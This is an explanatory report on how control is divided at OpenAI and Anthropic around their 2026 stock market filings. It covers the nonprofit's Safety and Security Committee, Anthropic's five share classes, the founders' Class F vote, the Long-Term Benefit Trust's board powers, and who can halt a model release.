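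The most useful testimony about control came from Kolter, who said the SSC had formally delayed two models without meeting resistance. As the committee's chair, he had some reason to present it as effective, but he testified under oath and the other side's lawyers could challenge him, so his account is stronger evidence than a company announcement. Taylor's "grantmaking organization" remark suggests weaker control, but he was answering a question about research staff.

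According to Musk's expert witness David Schizer, another obstacle is that OpenAI Group's bylaws require a two-thirds vote of nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive. This matters because the SSC can delay a model but has no power over the person who wants to release it. Schizer was working for one side, so the bylaws themselves would be better evidence. The court's exhibit list would show whether lawyers for either side introduced them at trial.

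In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Time limits on lawsuits protect defendants from old disputes, whether or not the accusation is true. For example, if a donor learns in 2019 that a charity has misused a gift, and the law allows three years to sue, a lawsuit filed in 2024 fails.

The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the nonprofit controls OpenAI in practice or whether the conversion was consistent with its charitable purpose. It should normally prevent Musk from bringing the same claims again unless he wins on appeal. It doesn't bind Bonta or Jennings, who were not parties. If either sued, a judge would have to decide separately whether the state had acted in time.

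### A draft that outsiders can't read

On 8 June 2026, less than a month after Kolter testified, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A confidential submission lets the SEC's staff review the document and request changes before investors or competitors see it. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said.

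The draft doesn't commit OpenAI to selling shares. The company said it had not decided on timing, that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, and that the filing gave it the option to go public sooner. ABC News put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. In July, Dina reported that a listing was possible in 2027, and in September, Not For Private Gain gave the timing as 2027 or sooner.

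If OpenAI goes ahead with the listing, a public version of the filing will appear on the SEC's website, normally at least 15 days before the company starts presenting the offering to investors. SEC rules require the company to describe the voting rights of its stock and attach its main governing documents, which would answer several questions about control.

| Open question | Where the answer should appear |
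|---|---|
| Does the nonprofit keep its Class N stock after a listing, and can those rights expire? | The description of the stock and the certificate that will apply after the listing |
| Does removing a director take two-thirds of all shares or only of those voted, and do the nonprofit's shares count? | The same certificate |
| Can holders of Class B stock vote to remove directors? | The same certificate |
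| How many directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive? | The bylaws |
| Which directors does OpenAI Group consider independent, and why? | The section on directors |
| How much stock does the nonprofit own, and what is its warrant worth? | The ownership table and financial notes |
| What must OpenAI Group submit to the SSC? | The SSC's contract, if OpenAI attaches it |

OpenAI would probably have to attach the SSC's contract, because the SEC's rules generally cover significant contracts between a company and a major stockholder. It could ask investors to accept some redactions. The nonprofit's written consent of September 2024, which defines the committee's authority, is less likely to appear because it is the stockholder's internal resolution rather than a contract with the company. A public filing could therefore show that OpenAI Group must obey the committee on "safety and security"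 without fully explaining what the committee may do.

A listing would also make the MOU's promise of a majority-independent board more important. Stock exchanges usually require one, but they exempt companies in which a single holder has more than half of the votes for directors. The nonprofit has all of those votes in OpenAI Group, so the company could probably claim the exemption, but the MOU would still require an independent majority.

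### Which listing steps need approval or notice

The MOU has no rule specific to a stock market listing. The changes made as part of a listing determine whether OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval and whether the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice.

| Possible step | Nonprofit's approval | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Sell new shares with no vote on directors | No | No |
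| Revise the Corporate Governance Guidelines to suit an exchange | Yes | No |
| Restate the certificate without harming Class N rights or changing the mission | No | No |
| Let public stockholders elect a director | Yes | Yes |
| Add an expiry date to the Class N rights | Yes | Yes |
| Change the mission in the certificate | Yes | Yes |

The first row is less certain than it looks, because new public shares might carry a vote on removing directors. Selling those shares would need the nonprofit's approval if the MOU counts such a vote as part of the "election of directors", as its exception for Class B stock may imply.

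An ordinary share sale could weaken the nonprofit without triggering any notice. If the nonprofit still owned 26% and OpenAI Group sold new shares amounting to a tenth of the enlarged company, the nonprofit's stake would fall to 23.4%. If removing a director takes two-thirds of all shares, the other stockholders could then do it with about 87% of their shares, down from 90%.

The nonprofit's stake may already be smaller than 26%. At a company value of $852 billion, 26% would be worth about $222 billion, but Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September. The two figures may rest on different valuations, so only a current ownership table would confirm the dilution. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies give the federal government 5% of their equity. It has not said whether it would issue new shares for this or take them from the nonprofit. Taking them from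 the nonprofit would reduce its stake much more.

Listing would also let many more investors sue over how OpenAI Group balances its mission against profit. To sue now, they need a 2% stake, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. After a listing, they would need only $2 million worth of shares. Those investors might want more caution or more profit.

For any step that does need the nonprofit's approval, nine of the eleven directors voting would also be directors of the company seeking that approval. Not For Private Gain has asked the nonprofit to publish any approvals it gives for a listing. The MOU doesn't require the nonprofit to publish them.

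## Anthropic's stock market filing and the founders' controlling share, October and November 2026

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The listing made Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders, a second powerful stockholder alongside the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Founder LLC holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, but the Trust still elects a majority of the board.

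Anthropic had announced a confidential draft of the filing on 1 June. Before the public version appeared, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Its leaders had never had such votes. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic amended the filing in early November to add third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. The October version is therefore not final, and the certificate of incorporation that took effect at the listing governs wherever the two differ.

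### Five classes of common stock

Investors can buy only Class A shares on the exchange. Anthropic describes all five share classes on the cover of the registration statement, and Lichtenberg adds details about how some of them end.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% while Class F lasts | Full | Doesn't convert into another class |
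| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None | A holder who joins a competitor loses it |
| F | Founder LLC, one share | 50.1% on general matters | None | Lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
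| T | The Trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None | No expiration date |

Each founder also owns about 240 million shares of Class A stock. The company's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares. Lichtenberg puts that holding at about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4% of the company, and the seven together own about 10%.

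Anthropic's largest suppliers can't vote in its elections because their Class N shares are nonvoting. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Amazon held that much and sold it all to unrelated investors, about 2 billion nonvoting shares would become voting shares. This would reduce other Class A holders' share of the vote, while the founders would keep their 50.1%.

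Class E stock, the least familiar of the five classes, has no financial value and gives employees a vote that doesn't depend on how much stock they own. The rule about people who join a competitor suggests that some others keep their Class E stock after leaving, since the rule would otherwise be unnecessary. A researcher who left for a university might then still have a vote, while one who left for OpenAI would not.

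### How one share carries 50.1% of the vote

Class F has no fixed number of votes. Its votes rise and fall with the number of Class A shares, so that it always has 50.1% of the total. If Class A has V votes and Class F has F votes, then:

F ÷ (V + F) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004V

With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 15.06 billion. Before the listing, Anthropic could have diluted the founders' control by selling stock, but selling stock no longer has that effect.

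In most companies with supervoting stock, a founder's shares have perhaps ten votes each, so a founder who sells or donates most of them gives up most of the votes. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but according to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over Class F. If seven founders each kept 4.8 million shares (2% of 240 million), they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control a majority of the general vote.

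The founders also own a tenth of the company, which is at least a tenth of Class A and brings their combined vote to 55% or more. CEO Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities can't revoke.

Anthropic warns Class A investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. The main exception is when the founders disagree.

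### When the founders disagree or leave

Founder LLC's members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, along with Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four are enough, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Amodeis need only two others to agree with them. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

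The number of founders needed for a decision falls as founders leave. If five remain, three can decide, and if three remain, two can. Class F would last until five of the seven had left, so two people could eventually cast a majority of the company's general vote.

If no majority of the remaining founders can agree, the Class F share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70% in favor. The Class F share then adds 35.07 percentage points to the votes in favor and 15.03 to those against, and the merger passes with 70%, as it would if Class F did not exist.

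This rule gives outside investors real power in a narrow case. It also gives the founders a reason to settle their differences, because a group that can't persuade a fourth member may leave the decision to people with very different interests.

Once Class F lapses, Class A holders elect the directors the Trust does not choose, and they decide most other stockholder votes. The Trust keeps its majority of the board, so Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had left.

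### What the Trust decides and what the founders decide

The Trust chooses most of the people who make the company's decisions, and the founders control most of the decisions that the law leaves to stockholders. Between them they can elect every director, but as Popular AI notes, their powers are not shares of the same vote and should not be added together.

| Decision | The Trust | The founders, through Class F |
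|---|---|---|
| Elect or remove the majority of directors | Decides | No vote |
| Elect the other directors | No vote | Decide |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Through its directors | Only through the directors they elect |
| Stop a model release | Through its directors | Only through the directors they elect, or as executives |
| Approve a merger or change the certificate | Its directors can refuse to propose it | Can approve or block it once the board proposes it |
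| Change the bylaws | No general vote | Have enough votes under Delaware's default rule |

The listing gave the founders the power to fill one more board seat. Holders of voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi, but Class F now votes on every seat that doesn't belong to the Trust. The founders can therefore choose three of the seven directors, up from the two that common stockholders elected before. If the September certificate's tie-break is still in force, the chief executive gets an extra vote when the board splits evenly, so those three directors would win any 3–3 vote held while a Trust seat was empty.

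The Trust's majority looks well protected against an expansion of the board. Anthropic defines it as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, so if the founders expanded the board from seven seats to eleven, the Trust would have to receive six. Larkmoor's certificate lacked this wording. But the definition counts seats whether or not they are filled, so the trustees still have to fill theirs.

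Bylaws might give the founders another way to limit the Trust. Delaware law lets a company's bylaws require more than a simple majority for board decisions, and it lets stockholders amend the bylaws. In principle, Founder LLC could adopt a rule that dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of at least five of the seven directors. The Trust would still elect four directors, but they could no longer dismiss him by themselves. OpenAI Group reportedly already has a similar rule.

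Anthropic could prevent this with a clause in its certificate, and Class E's limited voting rights may cover it. The certificates and bylaws are Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 of the registration statement. Companies usually attach older versions too, so the relevant ones are those that took effect at the listing.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders overrule the Trust only if the employees join them. On that reading, the Trust does not have ultimate control of Anthropic, because the founders and employees together can remove the trustees' power.

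Class E supports this reading. Anthropic created it as a separate class for employees, excluded the co-founders from it and limited its votes to a few matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections". Requiring a separate employee vote is an obvious way to stop the founders from changing the Trust with Class F votes alone. The Trust's terms are probably among the protected matters, though this is an inference from the two accounts.

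Mowshowitz's summary omits the clause and the percentage that each group must reach. Both should be in the Trust Agreement, which is now public. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Bilanz had called the Trust opaque four days before the filing, and loops had predicted on 7 October that the listing might make the agreement public. Anyone can now read the rules for replacing trustees and amending the Trust's terms, along with any limits on the trustees' choices.

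Three things in the Trust Agreement matter most:

- whether "overrule" means dismissing the trustees, rewriting their terms or dissolving the Trust
- whether founders and employees vote as separate groups, and what majority each needs
- whether the trustees or the directors they elect can delay the change

Loops also wanted to see the Voting Agreement. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but no document with that name. Investors in private companies usually let voting agreements end when the company goes public. If this one continued, it could still limit the Trust's choice of directors.

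The thresholds in the 2024 certificate can't have carried over unchanged. One route required separate approval from holders of preferred stock, which normally becomes common stock when a company lists. The other required 85% of all general votes, which Class F makes much easier for the founders to reach. The table shows what share of Class A votes the founders would need under three possible rules, assuming Class F counts in the vote.

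| Share of all general votes required | Share of Class A that must join Class F |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The founders' shares would account for at least 10 of those percentage points. An employee vote is a different kind of safeguard because no amount of Class A stock could replace it.

Class F largely answers one criticism made before the filing. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law about the power of outside investors. Those investors now can't reach even half of the general vote if the founders agree among themselves. If the founders were deadlocked and Class F followed Class A, a large enough majority of investors could reach any percentage of the general vote, though they might still need the employees' support.

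### Employees as a check on the founders

OpenAI's employees had no vote on Altman's dismissal in November 2023, but their support for him helped reverse it. Anthropic has apparently given its employees a formal role in a comparable dispute, so trustees who badly misjudged the company could lose their power through a vote instead of a mass resignation.

If many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, they are a better check on the founders than investors would be. They also know more than outsiders about whether a safety concern is serious. But the founders run the company that hires, pays and promotes them, and many employees own stock whose value depends on the success of the next model. In a dispute over a profitable release, the four trustees, who are part-time outsiders, would be asking employees to side with them against their own managers.

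How quickly each side can act may matter as much as how many votes it has. Suppose the trustees want to stop a release planned for Monday, and their directors won't act. Unless the certificate rules this out, the Trust can replace those directors by written consent, and the new majority can halt the release the same day. The founders would then need to organize an employee vote to overrule the trustees, which would probably take weeks. The Trust could therefore prevail in a dispute over one model but still lose a longer dispute over the company's direction.

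Anthropic would now find it hard to replace the trustees quietly, because a listed company must promptly report a change of control and any material change to its stockholders' rights.

### Controlled company status and the board's own rules

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust has the right to elect most of the directors, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. The company can therefore opt out of Nasdaq's requirements for a majority-independent board and for independent oversight of executive pay and director nominations, but its audit committee must still be independent.

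Nasdaq created the exemption because a controlling stockholder usually has its own money at stake and can protect its own interests, but the Trust has no money in Anthropic. Anthropic's directors may well be more independent of management than those of most listed companies, but Nasdaq's rules no longer guarantee that independence. If the trustees chose people close to the founders, ordinary investors would have little recourse.

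Anthropic's board is also due to become staggered later, with only some seats up for election each year. This makes little difference to investors while Class F lasts, because they can't win those elections anyway. After Class F lapses, someone who bought most of the Class A stock could replace every non-Trust director at one meeting if the board were not staggered. With three such seats and one up for election each year, it would take three annual meetings.

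A staggered board could make it harder for the Trust to remove the directors it elects. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and refusing to stop a risky release would probably not qualify. The trustees' main power in an emergency is to replace their directors without giving a reason, and they could lose that power unless the certificate preserves it once the board is staggered. Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions.

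The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of the company's own directors, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a separate corporation. Unless the certificate or bylaws provide otherwise, a board can normally change a committee's members or take back its powers by majority vote, so an order from Anthropic's committee would last only as long as most directors supported it.

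The committee can still be useful, because a few directors who study safety evidence closely are more likely to notice a problem than a full board that hears about it for ten minutes. If the Trust's directors hold a majority of the board, they can choose who sits on the committee. But the board could withdraw any right the committee has, so its members would have to persuade their colleagues.

### The case for insulating the founders

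Anthropic justifies Class F by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They started the company because of their views about AI risk and have promised to give away most of their wealth, a commitment that new investors haven't made. Without Class F, investors could elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose and vote on any merger the board proposed. They could also campaign for new leaders whenever a delayed model hurt the share price.

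Founders' control is now common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns are a reason for investors to tolerate Class F, but not evidence that founders make safer decisions.

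*Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) summarized the arrangement in the heading "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control". The arrangement is honest in that Anthropic states it on the cover of the filing, and people who dislike it can invest elsewhere.

The founders' control over votes protects them from unhappy shareholders much more than from financial pressure. On 30 June Anthropic had $112 billion in cash and equivalents and $19 billion in short-term investments, so it can go for some time without asking investors for more. But by the November amendment it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, almost seven times that total. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of sales.

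Some of Anthropic's partners have also tied their money to its growth. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. If the Trust's directors delayed a model for six months and revenue fell short, Google couldn't vote against them, but it might be able to withhold money Anthropic needed. The targets are among the terms Anthropic blacked out in the exhibits, so outsiders can't tell how much a delay would cost.

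A listing also creates some legal pressure, because it lets holders of $2 million worth of shares sue over the balancing duty, and even a weak case can be expensive and distracting. Rijo cites reports of an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, at which the earlier 2% requirement would have meant a stake of $30 billion to $40 billion.

### The case against concentrating power in seven people

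The weakness of Class F is that it works against investors even when they are right. If the founders became careless about safety, a pension fund that wanted more caution would be as powerless as a hedge fund that wanted faster releases. Delaware's balancing duty binds directors but not stockholders, so the founders can vote the Class F share without weighing competing interests, unless the founder agreement requires them to.

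Several founders are also executives, including Dario Amodei, who runs the company, and Daniela Amodei, who is its president and chairs its board. Popular AI objects that judgments about safety, access and acceptable uses of Claude would stay with a small group for years. Customers have no vote on these judgments, and buying stock doesn't give them an effective one.

The Trust is supposed to check the founders' power, so the objection is strongest if Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the Trust with their employees' help. Before the filing, critics mainly worried that investors would weaken the Trust. Class F makes the founders, whom the trustees would have to restrain, more of a threat to it. The founders' need for employee support is a meaningful limit, but employees are less independent than a court or an attorney general.

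Some power to overrule the Trust is reasonable, on much the same grounds Anthropic gave for its failsafe in 2023, when it called the Trust an experiment. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, still described the wider structure as an experiment in a discussion with Roberto Tallarita. An experiment needs a way to correct mistakes, and founders and employees are probably better at recognizing them than new investors. Ideally, though, the people able to correct the Trust would not be the ones it oversees.

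Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic played down in the filing both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that it would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too. If he is right, the founders' insulation from investors matters less than it seems to, because they would often keep pace with competitors anyway.

### Who decides whether the public benefits

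Someone also has to judge whether Anthropic is achieving its purpose, and under Delaware law that is the company's own board. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) shows how this works. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that the report lays out "how we define success". The company chose five goals, assessed its own progress toward them and published the result:

1. solving the technical problems of AI safety
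2. making AI safety a universal practice backed by law
3. strengthening democracy and global stability
4. expanding prosperity and human flourishing
5. sharing AI's benefits with everyone

Delaware law requires only a report to stockholders every two years, but Anthropic published its report and plans to do so every year. The Trust, whose members have no stake in the company, also contributed a closing commentary.

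The goals are so broad that it would be hard to fail them clearly. The foreword describes protein designs, faster reports on an Ebola outbreak and more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude. These benefits are real, but they come from using Claude, which also brings in revenue, so they don't show what the board does when safety and revenue conflict. A more demanding report would list the models that Anthropic delayed or withheld, who objected to each release and what the delays cost.

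The Trust is best placed to ask for such a report. Its directors can set the objectives and standards if they have a majority of the board, and the trustees can replace directors who refuse. Investors with enough stock can sue over the balance the board strikes, but a court would start from the board's account of its goals.
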